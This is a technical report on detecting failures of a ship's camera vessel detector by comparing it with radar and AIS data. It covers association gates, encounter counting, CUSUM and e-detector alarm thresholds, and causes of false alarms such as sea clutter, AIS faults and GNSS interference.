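The software should also show how many objects it excluded and why. If radar shows 80 vessels and only three are eligible, a normal unmatched rate is very weak evidence that the camera detector is working. The display should then read "not verified", in line with the IMO rule that an integrated navigation system should warn when it can't verify its data.

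### The association gate

After these steps, the software looks for a camera box near each predicted position, and the association gate sets the maximum distance allowed between them. Suppose the errors remaining in a corrected AIS bearing at one nautical mile have standard deviations of 0.3° from the vessel's position, 0.5° from the ship's own heading and 0.2° from the camera mount. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.6°.

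A wider gate rejects fewer correct pairs but is more likely to contain an unrelated box. Suppose that three spare boxes, from boats without AIS or from false detections, lie at random across a 60° image. If the detector misses a vessel, the chance that at least one of these boxes falls within G degrees of the predicted bearing is about 1 − exp(−0.1·G). The next table also shows the effect of the example's uncorrected 4° error when it applies to every vessel.

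| Gate either side | Correct pairs rejected, positions corrected | Correct pairs rejected, 4° error left in | Real misses hidden by another box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 40% | Almost all | 5% |
| 1° | 10% | Almost all | 10% |
| 2° | 0.1% | Almost all | 18% |
| 5° | Almost none | 5% | 39% |

Without the position corrections, only the 5° gate works for a healthy detector. But with that gate, a detector that misses 30% of vessels would show an unmatched rate of only about 18%. Correcting the positions makes a 2° gate possible, which raises that rate to about 25%. Crowded water would hide more misses at any gate width.

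A fixed angle is still a crude gate, because the errors change with range. *Sensor Allocation and Online-Learning-based Path Planning for Maritime Situational Awareness Enhancement* (2023) models the position errors of radar and cameras as growing with distance and the AIS error as constant. An AIS error of 10 metres is 1.2° at a quarter of a nautical mile but only 0.3° at one nautical mile. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025) also accounts for the age of a report. It uses an elliptical gate that grows as the report ages, faster along the vessel's track than across it, because an error in speed usually shifts the position more than an error in course.

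A statistical distance test includes all this in one number. It divides each difference between two reports by that difference's standard deviation, σ, and combines the results. For independent errors the formula is

D² = (Δ₁/σ₁)² + (Δ₂/σ₂)² + …

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The software accepts a pair as a candidate if D is below a limit, often 3. With normally distributed errors, a limit of 3 rejects 0.3% of correct pairs when the test uses one quantity, 1.1% with two and 6.1% with four. A test on four quantities needs a limit of about 4 to reject only 0.3%.

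The standard deviations have to come from measurements. In NavEYE, Liu and colleagues paired AIS reports with radar tracks by latitude, longitude, speed and course, with a limit of 3. They set the standard deviation for course at 3, presumably in degrees, so a course difference above 9° ruled out a pair. But for the one ferry whose true track they recorded, the average course error was 11.6° for radar and 15.2° for AIS, so the limit probably ruled out many correct pairs. The method found 80% of the true pairs, and 83% of the pairs it made were correct. Pairing errors also matter for the radar tracks confirmed by AIS in the previous section, although a wrong pair may still involve two real vessels.

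### Choosing among the candidates

If several boxes are inside the gate, the software can take the nearest one or find the best set of pairs across the whole image. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best set by minimising the total mismatch while using each box only once. It needs a "no match" option so that a leftover box isn't paired with whichever vessel remains. The 2022 work on constrained channels provides one by assigning a vanished vessel to a "null" target.

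Liu and colleagues tested these choices on a voyage near Zhoushan, China. With bearing alone, NavEYE matched 32% of the labelled pairs, because vessels in channels and ports often lie in nearly the same direction. Adding range raised this to 73% with nearest-neighbour matching and 83% with the Hungarian algorithm. In open water both methods reached 97%, so the choice between them matters mainly in traffic.

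The range came from the height of the box's lower edge in the image. From a camera 12.5 metres above the water, a waterline one nautical mile away is only 0.39° below the horizontal. An uncorrected pitch of 0.2° would make that vessel appear to be two nautical miles away. The range estimate can still separate a near ship from a distant one on the same bearing, but it should have a wide tolerance.

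| Source | Setting | Matching rule | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ship's camera, radar and AIS | Bearing and range, Hungarian algorithm | 83% overall; 97% in open water, 75% in narrow channels, 80% in ports |
| Gülsoylu and colleagues | Shore webcams and AIS | Nearest box after projection | 85% with fixed cameras, 39% with panning ones |
| Holst and colleagues | Shore camera and AIS | Position and width in the image | 71% of all visible vessels |

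The percentages are not directly comparable. The 71% figure counts every vessel without usable AIS data as a failure, but a check that starts from AIS would never include those vessels. Leaving them out gives 410 correct matches for 431 vessels, or 95%. Among the other 21, the detector missed three vessels and the gate rejected three correct pairs, so half of the unmatched vessels would have been errors of the comparison rather than of the detector. The camera stood on a riverbank, with most vessels 150 to 400 metres away, so the result is weak evidence about distant traffic at sea.

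The panning cameras did badly mainly because the software often misjudged where they were pointing. It also failed to remove AIS reports from vessels outside the image, and matched them to the nearest box instead. A ship's camera that pans needs an accurate angle sensor before it can be used in the check.

The NavEYE figures are the closest to the intended use, but they come from 135 minutes of data on one route. Liu and colleagues also chose the weights and cut-offs separately for each type of water and used all the images for testing, so performance on an unfamiliar route may be lower. Open water is a better place to run the check, because if a quarter of pairs fail in narrow channels even with a healthy detector, a moderate loss of detection there will be hard to notice.

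Methods that follow vessels over time can resolve some ambiguous cases. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Graph Learning-Driven Multi-Vessel Association* that matching single points is fast and works for well-separated vessels but does poorly in dense traffic or with missing data. *Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (2023) matches whole AIS and video tracks and uses predicted movement to keep following vessels that others block from view. In a failure check, however, a tracker that fills gaps in the camera data can hide the detector's misses, so the software should use the track to decide which vessel is which and count only actual detections.

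Some cases will remain uncertain. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026) compares AIS with vessel noise picked up by an undersea cable and finds cases in which several vessels could explain one signal. It recommends treating AIS as cooperative reporting rather than as a definitive reference. A camera check can record "ambiguous" when two vessels could match the same box. It should exclude these cases from the unmatched rate but display how many there are, because a large number of them can hide misses, as the visibility filter can.

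### Counting encounters instead of images

A vessel in view for ten minutes appears in 600 images at one image a second. These images are not independent tests, because the vessel's size, colour and background barely change from one to the next. If a patch of salt on the camera blocks the view in the vessel's direction, the detector may miss the vessel in every image.

Suppose ten vessels each appear in 100 images and the average miss rate is 5%. Treating the 1,000 images as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the results for each vessel are perfectly correlated, there are only ten independent tests and the standard error is 6.9 points. The true standard error is usually between these figures, so assuming independence would make chance variation look like a fault.

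The check should therefore give each eligible encounter one result, however many images it contains. Requiring only one match per encounter is too lenient. If errors were independent, a detector that finds a vessel in only one image out of ten would still pass 99.8% of encounters with 60 images. Requiring a match in at least half of the images from the first minute of eligibility is stricter and gives a prompt result. That minute should begin when radar or AIS data make the vessel eligible, not when the camera first detects it.

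A ship on a parallel course counts as one encounter, even if it stays in view for three hours. Splitting that time into 180 one-minute encounters would treat correlated images as independent. The software should still record detections throughout the encounter, because a sudden loss of a vessel that the camera had been detecting is useful evidence.

Each record should contain the range, bearing, expected width, measured visibility, result and any reason for exclusion. With saved images, a person can review the unmatched encounters and separate detector misses from matching errors. Vadachennimalai Selvaraj (2023) added a manual check of this kind in *Machine Learning for IWT Ship Traffic Analysis*, after using software to compare three days of river video with AIS. On a ship, this review is most useful while the operator is establishing the baseline rate.

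### Comparing more than presence

Matched pairs can reveal faults that don't stop the camera from detecting vessels, such as a shifted mount. The average signed bearing difference across the pairs measures the shift, but this needs a wider gate than the presence test, because a 3° shift would leave few matched pairs with a 2° gate.

Range differences can show an error in the camera's tilt, though pitch makes single values noisy. Box width is steadier, and comparing it with the width expected from AIS can reveal boxes that cover only part of a ship or include background. Comparing the detector's class with the ship type in AIS can show whether the detector confuses types such as fishing vessels and tugs. The two systems use different categories, and crews sometimes enter the wrong type, so a change in the rate of class disagreements is more informative than any single disagreement.

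## Setting the alarm threshold

The comparison marks each eligible encounter as matched or unmatched. Even a healthy camera detector leaves some encounters unmatched, so the software needs a rule for deciding when there are too many to explain by chance. In the earlier radar example, 8% of encounters go unmatched with a healthy detector and 32% with salt on the lens. The rule can raise a false alarm while the rate is still 8%, or respond too slowly after it rises to 32%. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

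### Recording the baseline

The baseline rate should be measured on the ship's own cameras, radar and route, because it includes false radar tracks and matching errors as well as the detector's misses. The operator can record it in the first weeks of service, with a clean lens, a mounting angle checked against landmarks and the software version the maker tested. Manual review of unmatched encounters matters most during these weeks, because a fault that is already present becomes part of the baseline and the check will never report it.

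A reliable baseline needs many encounters. The standard error of a rate p measured over n independent encounters is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 encounters and a measured rate of 8%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 5% and 11%. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either side of the measured rate takes about 2,800 encounters, or 12 days at ten an hour.

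A single figure for all conditions also causes trouble when the traffic changes. Suppose the detector misses 2% of large, near vessels and 26% of small, distant ones. If three quarters of the encounters are with large, near vessels, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 26% = 8%. On a route with the opposite proportions it is 20%, even though the detector has not changed.

Light, sea state and traffic also change the healthy rate, through contrast, false radar tracks and wrong pairings, but recording a separate rate for every combination soon becomes impractical. Three classes each of range, size, light and sea state, with two of traffic, make 162 combinations, and 2,000 encounters would leave about 12 for each. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they monitor deaths after surgery, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them. The method in *Modeling the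 patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* is to fit a logistic regression to past cases:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·s

Here p is the chance of death and s is a score for the patient's risk before the operation. With the fitted values b₀ = −3.68 and b₁ = 0.0768, the predicted chance is 2.5% at a score of 0 and 10.5% at a score of 20. A ship could replace the score with range, expected width in pixels, the sun's height, sea state and the number of vessels nearby. The software would then estimate half a dozen coefficients instead of 162 rates, and use them to calculate a baseline for each encounter. In the simple form of the model, the effects add up on the logarithmic scale. Low sun and a rough sea together may have a larger effect than this sum, so the operator should compare predicted and recorded rates for such combinations.

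### A fixed count in a window

The simplest rule divides the encounters into separate groups of 20 and raises an alarm if a group contains at least k misses. If each encounter has the same miss rate p and the results are independent, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ C(20, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j encounters out of 20.

| Misses needed for an alarm | False alarms per window, at 8% | Detection per window, at 32% | Average time between false alarms, at 10 encounters an hour |
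|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1% | 92% | 28 hours |
| 5 | 1.8% | 82% | 4.5 days |
| 6 | 0.4% | 66% | 22 days |

At ten encounters an hour, a twenty-encounter window lasts two hours. If the threshold is five misses and the detector fails at the start of a window, software that checks the count only at the end of each window takes 24 encounters on average to detect the failure. Raising the alarm at the fifth miss reduces the average to 18 without changing the chance of a false alarm in the window.

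Designers often prefer a sliding window, which checks the latest 20 encounters after every new one. These more frequent checks make it more likely that five misses will fall within a window by chance. By a standard approximation, false alarms occur on average about every 360 encounters, or a day and a half, compared with every 1,090 for separate windows. A designer who applies the table's 1.8% to a sliding window will therefore get about three times as many false alarms as planned.

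All these figures hold only if the encounters are independent, a condition that real traffic can easily violate. If vessels always sailed in pairs, so close together that the detector either found both or missed both, twenty encounters would give only ten independent results, and reaching five misses would take three missed pairs. The chance of a false alarm would rise from 1.8% to 4.0%, and the chance of detection would fall from 82% to 67%. Counting each pair as one encounter would remove this dependence.

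### The cumulative sum test

A window forgets everything before its first encounter and gives all its encounters equal weight, wherever the misses fall. The statistician E. S. Page proposed an alternative in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It keeps a running score S, which it updates after each encounter:

S = max(0, previous S + w)

The weight w is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the degraded rate divided by its probability at the baseline rate. A miss is four times as likely at 32% as at 8%, so it adds ln(0.32/0.08) = 1.39. A match is less likely at the degraded rate, so it adds ln(0.68/0.92) = −0.30. The software raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, for example 5. Four misses in a row reach that threshold, as do five misses in eleven encounters if the last encounter is a miss.

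The score never goes below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons' performance, explains that this limit lets a deterioration show quickly even after a long run of good results. Without it, 100 healthy encounters would lower the score to about −17 on average, and a degraded detector would then need about 70 encounters to bring it back to zero.

After the failure, the score rises on average by

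0.32 × 1.39 − 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.238

per encounter, so it takes about 5/0.238 = 21 encounters to reach 5. This estimate ignores the limit at zero and the amount by which the last miss overshoots the threshold. The two errors nearly cancel, and a fuller calculation starting from zero gives 20. That is two hours in busy water with ten encounters an hour, and ten hours with two an hour. Some failures take much longer than the average, and roughly one in ten will need 40 encounters or more.

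While the detector is healthy, the score falls by an average of 0.167 per encounter and stays near zero most of the time. False alarms come about 1,700 encounters apart, or about a week at ten encounters an hour. Using separate windows, with an alarm as soon as a window reaches its fifth miss, gives a similar delay of 18 to 20 encounters, depending on where in the window the failure begins, but a false alarm every 1,090 encounters. The CUSUM test therefore gives about a third fewer false alarms in this example.

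In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's test for a given average interval between false alarms, as Ram and Ramdas (2026) recall in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. The proof assumes that results are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. On a ship, the distribution before the change is known only approximately, and the distribution after it is hardly known at all.

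The test also works with a different baseline for each encounter. If R is the factor by which a failure multiplies the odds of a miss, the weights given in *Debate* are

miss: ln(R / (1 − p + R·p)), match: ln(1 / (1 − p + R·p))

Raising the miss rate from 8% to 32% multiplies the odds of a miss by 5.4, and putting p = 0.08 into these formulas again gives 1.39 for a miss and −0.30 for a match. For a large, near vessel with a baseline miss rate of 2%, a miss adds 1.60 and a match subtracts only 0.08. For a small, distant one with a baseline of 26%, a miss adds 0.92 and a match subtracts 0.76. Missing a nearby tanker is therefore stronger evidence of failure than missing a distant dinghy, but detecting the tanker is weaker evidence that the detector is healthy.

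Underestimating the baseline rate makes false alarms much more frequent. If the software assumes a healthy rate of 8% but the true rate is 10%, the average interval between false alarms falls from 1,700 encounters to about 650. At a true rate of 12%, it falls to about 310 encounters, which takes little more than a day in busy water. When the baseline record is short, it is safer to assume a rate near the upper end of the plausible range and accept slower detection.

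### Choosing the degraded rate

The figure of 32% came from an assumed amount of salt, and a real fault may be smaller or larger. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines the second rate in the weights as the "smallest unacceptable failure probability". A sensible way to choose this rate is therefore to judge what the ship can tolerate rather than to forecast the next fault.

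For a camera detector, this judgement is easier to make using detection probability. In the radar example, a rate of 32% meant that the detector found 70% of real vessels. With the same 3% of false tracks, a rate of 16% means that it finds 87%. If the collision-avoidance software cannot work safely when the detector finds 87% of vessels, the test should use a rate of 16%.

The choice matters most for small faults. With the weights 1.39 and −0.30, the score rises on average only if the unmatched rate is above 18%. If a fault raises the rate from 8% to 16%, the score still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on a chance run of unmatched results. The next table compares the test tuned to 32% with one tuned to 16%, whose weights are 0.69 and −0.09. The second test has a threshold of about 3.6, so that both tests have the same interval between false alarms. The figures come from the usual random-walk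 approximation and are accurate to within perhaps 10%.

| True unmatched rate | Test tuned to 32%, encounters until alarm | Test tuned to 16%, encounters until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (healthy) | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 16% | 110 | 85 |
| 20% | 56 | 52 |
| 32% | 20 | 23 |
| 100% (blind) | 4 | 6 |

A test tuned to the smaller fault detects a large failure three encounters later and a small one about 25 encounters sooner, which is worthwhile for most ships. Detecting the small failure still takes 85 encounters, or more than eight hours in busy water and almost two days in quiet water, so neither test can detect a moderate loss of performance quickly.

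### Bounds that hold however often the software looks

The window rule has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm per window, but software that runs for a month at ten encounters an hour tests 360 windows. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.982³⁶⁰, or more than 99%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) makes the same criticism of ADWIN, a widely used change detector whose bound applies to a single window. More data means more implicit tests, which raises the total chance of a false alarm.

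Statisticians have developed tests whose bounds hold over the whole sequence, often under the name "anytime-valid". The basic idea is a bet against the healthy detector. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 4 after each miss (0.32/0.08) and by 0.74 after each match (0.68/0.92). If the detector is healthy, the average multiplier is

0.08 × 4 + 0.92 × 0.74 = 1

so the bet is fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use for a robot's safety monitor, says that such a stake has at most a chance α of ever reaching 1/α. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, whether the software looks once a day or after every encounter.

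But this bet loses almost all of its stake while the detector is healthy. It is the CUSUM score without the limit at zero, so it recovers just as slowly. If the failure comes after 100 healthy encounters, the stake takes about 90 more encounters to reach 100. Cao and colleagues avoid much of this by starting a new bet in each episode, such as one run of a robot. Their bound then applies to each episode separately, so a ship that starts a new 1% test on each of 100 voyages should expect up to one false alarm in total.

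Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet at every observation and adding the stakes together. With L as the latest multiplier, the total R follows a short rule:

R = L × (previous R + 1)

Five misses in a row raise R from 0 to 4, then 20, 84, 340 and 1,364. In a healthy detector, the average value of R after n encounters is n, because each encounter adds one new stake and the bets are fair. An alarm threshold of b therefore guarantees an average of at least b encounters before the first false alarm. For example, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 encounters, with no simulation needed.

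The same guarantee applies to the CUSUM test but is very conservative there. A CUSUM threshold of 5 corresponds to a stake of e⁵ ≈ 148, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 148 encounters between false alarms, while the calculated average is about 1,700.

A rule can average many encounters before a false alarm and still often raise one early. A rule that raised an alarm at the first encounter half the time, and otherwise after 2,000, would average about 1,000 and be useless. The summed bets avoid this problem. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that their chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. Setting b to 500/0.05 = 10,000 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over a voyage of 500 encounters. Ramdas also shows that t can count samples collected instead of time elapsed, so a ship waiting at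 anchor with no eligible encounters uses up none of its false-alarm allowance.

The guarantees do not require encounters to be independent. In Shin and colleagues' version for yes-or-no data, the chance of a miss can vary between observations, but it must never exceed the baseline given everything that happened before. The vessels sailing in pairs break this condition, because once the detector misses the first of a pair, it is certain to miss the second. The guarantees therefore still hold when the mix of traffic changes, if the baseline for each encounter is right, but not when misses cluster.

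They also help with the unknown degraded rate. Ram and Ramdas use the multiplier

L = 1 + λ·(x/m − 1)

where m is the baseline, x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a match, and λ is the share of the stake at risk. With m = 0.08, a λ of 0.26 gives the multipliers 4 and 0.74, and a λ of 0.087 gives those of the test tuned to 16%. Their detector runs many values of λ at once and takes a weighted average of the totals, so the designer need not choose one fault size. The average is still a valid test with the same false-alarm guarantee.

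Making false alarms rarer increases the detection delay only modestly. Ram and Ramdas prove that, as the required average interval γ becomes very long, the delay of any valid rule grows at least as fast as ln(γ)/K, and that their detector achieves this rate. K measures how different the two rates are, and for 8% against 32% it is the 0.238 from the CUSUM calculation. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about ln(10)/0.238, or ten encounters, to the delay. The formula is not accurate for the delay itself at ordinary settings. For γ = 1,700 it gives 31 encounters, whereas the CUSUM test needs 20.

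Two experimental results from other fields are encouraging, but neither covers rare misses in clustered ship traffic. Shin and colleagues simulated a rate changing from 50% to 60%, with an average of 500 observations between false alarms. A CUSUM test that knew both rates had a worst average delay of 91 observations, compared with 124 for a method that estimated the new rate from the data. Their summed-bet test, which knew only that the new rate lay between 51% and 99%, was often at least as fast as the CUSUM test, mainly when the change came late. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the set level in all 148 cases without a real violation.

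Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is stricter than setting a minimum average interval between false alarms. Shin and colleagues note that under the stricter limit, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time already in service. That limit suits a single voyage or trial, but the average interval is a more practical target for a check that runs for years.

### A baseline that follows the fault

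If the software updates the baseline from recent data to follow changes in traffic and season, it can miss camera faults, because many of them develop slowly. Suppose that salt raises the unmatched rate by one percentage point every 100 encounters, from 8% to 32% over ten days in busy water. A baseline that averages the last 600 encounters reflects the rate about 300 encounters ago, so it stays about three points behind. When the true rate is 20%, the baseline is 17%, and the software detects nothing unusual. By the time the rate reaches 32% and the detector misses 30% of real vessels, the baseline has risen to 29%.

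With the baseline fixed at 8%, the CUSUM test tuned to 32% would probably raise an alarm before the rate reached 15%. But with a fixed baseline, a harmless change in traffic can look like a fault. The regression model reduces this problem by adjusting for measured conditions while keeping the performance expected of a healthy detector in each condition fixed.

Some tests need no recorded baseline. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes one that checks for any change in the data, whatever their initial distribution. This would be useful on a new ship, but it would not detect a fault that was already present when the record began.

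If the software must adapt, it should do so only on evidence that the detector is healthy. A robot monitor described by Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, follows a rule of this kind. The monitor learns after each task whether the robot succeeded, and it moves its alarm threshold only after successes:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (a − 0.1)

Here a is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the successful task and 0 otherwise, and 0.1 is the target false-alarm rate. In simulation, this kept false alarms near the target except when light and objects changed together. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is provably within about two percentage points of the target.

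Jadhav and colleagues point out that this bound does not cover detection. The method's main input is also missing on a ship, because nobody tells the software after each encounter whether the detector is healthy. The nearest equivalent is a scheduled inspection, in which the crew cleans the lens and checks the mount, and a person reviews the unmatched images. The operator could update the baseline after each inspection, keep the original for comparison, and investigate any increase of more than two or three points.

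### Working back from the tolerable delay

The hospital literature, including *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, presents the threshold as a trade-off between the average number of observations before a false alarm and the average number needed to detect a real change. At sea, the second number is limited by how long the ship can safely rely on a degraded detector without knowing it. That time depends on who or what else is keeping a lookout. A ship with an officer on the bridge can tolerate a longer delay than one whose operator watches several vessels from shore.

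Multiplying the tolerable delay in hours by the expected number of encounters per hour gives the number of encounters available for detecting a failure. That number determines the threshold and the false-alarm interval, which the operator can then accept or reject. For the CUSUM test, raising the threshold by 1 adds about four encounters of delay and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer.

| Encounters an hour | Tolerable average delay | Encounters available | Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
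|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 hours | 30 | 7.4 | 11 weeks |
| 10 | 2 hours | 20 | 5 | 1 week |
| 2 | 10 hours | 20 | 5 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 | Alarm at the first miss | 6 hours |

In the last row, the ship has only four encounters in two hours of quiet water. Even an alarm that sounds at the first miss takes three encounters on average to catch a failing detector, and it gives a false alarm every 12 or 13 encounters when the detector is healthy. No statistical rule can do much better with so little data. The ship must then either get other evidence, for example by panning the camera towards an unmatched track, or treat the detector as unverified until more vessels come within range.

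A designer may also set the threshold by first limiting the chance of a false alarm. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a statistics package for hospitals, finds the CUSUM threshold by simulation. Its example limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a year in a hospital with one operation a day. For the same 5% limit over one month in busy water, with 7,200 encounters, the average interval between false alarms must be about 140,000 encounters. This raises the threshold to about 9.4 and the average detection delay to 38 encounters, or nearly four hours.

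The designer can test thresholds by replaying the ship's own data, recorded while the detector was healthy, in stretches of several hours and in the original order. This keeps convoys and patches of glare together, so it is better than simulating each encounter independently, which would repeat the weak assumption behind the tables. The designer can raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough in the replayed data, then recalculate the delay for that threshold.

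## Why the check misfires, and how often

The false-alarm intervals in the previous section hold only if the unmatched rate stays at its baseline while the camera detector is healthy, so that a false alarm requires an unlucky run of misses. But rough water, wrong AIS reports or a compass error can raise the rate while the detector works as well as before. These alarms tend to recur for as long as the cause lasts. Most of these causes leave a pattern that software can look for.

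### False radar tracks

Waves reflect radar pulses, producing echoes called sea clutter. A single stray echo does little harm, because tracking software starts a track only after several echoes appear in about the same place. But a steep wave can return echoes on successive turns of the antenna, and the next crest may arrive near the track's predicted position. The software then combines these echoes into a track of a slow, erratic object that does not exist, so the camera cannot detect it.

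Even a moderate increase in false tracks makes false alarms much more frequent. If the share of false tracks rises from 3% to 10% and the detector still finds 95% of real vessels, the unmatched rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The CUSUM test tuned to 32% then raises a false alarm every 110 to 310 encounters instead of every 1,700. In busy water, that means about one false alarm a day.

Clutter tracks are mostly short-lived, lie within a few miles of the ship and are more common upwind. Some other false echoes appear in more predictable positions. The antenna's weak side beams can make a large ship nearby appear at its true range but on several wrong bearings. A pulse that bounces twice between two hulls produces a second echo on the same bearing at twice the range. A pulse that reflects off the ship's own funnel produces a false echo in the direction of the funnel. These false echoes move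 with a real vessel, so software can look for a stronger echo at the matching range or bearing.

A simple remedy is to count a radar track only after it has lasted three minutes, the time IMO allows a tracker to predict an object's motion. This removes most clutter but delays the check. Including the sea state in the baseline also helps. The strongest remedy is to count only radar tracks that AIS confirms.

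The share of false tracks depends heavily on the radar set, its tuning and the weather, so each operator has to measure it by reviewing unmatched tracks. The 2,206 radar tracks in the NavEYE data are a poor guide to that share because Liu and colleagues ran the radar in manual plotting mode. A person selecting targets leaves out much of the clutter that an automatic tracker might follow.

### Small craft without AIS

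International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and on all passenger ships, and the European Union adds fishing vessels longer than 15 metres (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures*). Most yachts and motorboats are exempt. In the riverbank images that Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop used, about a quarter of the visible vessels had no usable AIS data.

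When radar is the reference channel, these boats cause false alarms because even a healthy detector misses many of them. In the earlier traffic example, a summer weekend with as many small, distant boats as large, near vessels would raise the unmatched rate from 8% to 14%.

The increase varies with the date and the ship's position relative to the coast, and it occurs among radar tracks without AIS. Light haze can produce the same split between large and small vessels, so the software should compare small craft with their own baseline. Radar doesn't measure a boat's length, but echo strength and distance from the nearest harbour are rough substitutes. Boats that don't transmit AIS are not counted when AIS is the reference channel.

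### Late and wrongly entered AIS data

An AIS report can reach the software late but with a new timestamp, for instance after a relay or receiver has stored it and sent it again. Dead reckoning cannot correct this error because the report looks fresh. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) describes a vessel moving at 7.1 metres a second that reappeared at its old position 57 seconds later, when it had travelled about 400 metres. If a ship saw that vessel side-on at one nautical mile, the bearing error would be 12°, far outside a 2° association gate.

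Park and colleagues examined about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 vessels off Korea in November and December 2024. They used only the message types that larger ships send, so the figures in the next table do not cover small craft.

| Fault | Vessels affected | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old report sent again with a new time | 33.9% | 0.25% |
| Two ships using one identity number | 0.38% | 0.10% |
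| Lasting position fault on one ship | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Brief position fault on one ship | 5.8% | 0.01% |

A third of the vessels had at least one repeated report, but only about one message in 400 was a repeat. An encounter rule that requires a match in half of the first minute's images will usually tolerate one bad report from a ship that transmits every few seconds. The messages came from a national archive, and some of the repeats may have arisen on the way there, so a ship's own receiver may pick up fewer.

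Park and colleagues discard a report as a repeat if a moving vessel sends exactly the same latitude, longitude, speed and course as before. They keep such reports from slow or stationary vessels, which can correctly send the same values twice. When two vessels share an identity number, their reports look like one vessel jumping back and forth between two places. If the software splits the reports into two tracks, each track is smooth.

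Installers can also enter a ship's dimensions wrongly. The 250-metre ship in the earlier example has its antenna 25 metres from the stern. If the installer swaps the distances to bow and stern, the software places the centre of the hull 200 metres too far aft, which is a 6° error at one nautical mile. The ship then fails the comparison on every side-on encounter but matches when it is heading straight for the camera. The software can compare the ship's AIS position with its radar track and exclude that ship's AIS data if the offset keeps returning.

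### Falsified AIS positions

A crew can also make its AIS transmitter broadcast a false position. According to MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report*, a Chinese research vessel stayed in the Bashi Channel, north of the Philippines, for several days in September 2026 while its AIS broadcast a position somewhere else. Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, says tankers evading sanctions increasingly manipulate AIS to hide port calls and cargo transfers. It counted 2,108 vessels in this "dark fleet" in the first quarter of 2026.

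When a ship falsifies its AIS position, the false position has an AIS report but no radar echo and no vessel in the image, while the true position has an echo and a camera detection but no AIS report. A single such ship adds one miss to the count, which raises the CUSUM score by 1.39. The alarm threshold is 5, so isolated falsification will rarely set off the alarm. If the check requires a radar track at the reported position, the false report adds no miss.

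### Satellite-navigation interference

Interference with satellite navigation is more serious because it affects many ships at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A ship's AIS takes its position from the satellite receiver, so the ship then unintentionally broadcasts a wrong position. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes how other ships receive these false positions and show them on their charts.

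Windward publishes most of the available counts. It reported an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026 (PortNews, *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*, 2026).

| Period | Area | Vessels affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Worldwide | More than 13,000 | Windward |
| October to December 2025 | Worldwide | About 6,700 | Windward |
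| 7 March 2026 | Middle East Gulf | More than 1,650 | Windward |
| July to September 2026 | Worldwide | 124,235 | PortNews |

The last figure is about 18 times the count for late 2025. The war in the Gulf explains some of the increase, but a jump of that size may also reflect a change in the counting method, so the rows don't reliably show a trend. One measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm provides a steadier series. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports 11 cases of interference there in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 up to the article's publication.

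GPS interference also occurs far from any conflict. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an hour in January 2026 when at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach showed position jumps. One container ship briefly reported a speed of more than 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause.

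The most obvious AIS errors do the least damage to the camera check. Filtering against a chart removes positions on land before the comparison, so the check loses AIS confirmation for those ships but records no false misses. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (May 2026) reported about 120 ships in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots without changing position. During an episode in June 2025, 97% of the affected vessels appeared to jump onto land, according to Windward.

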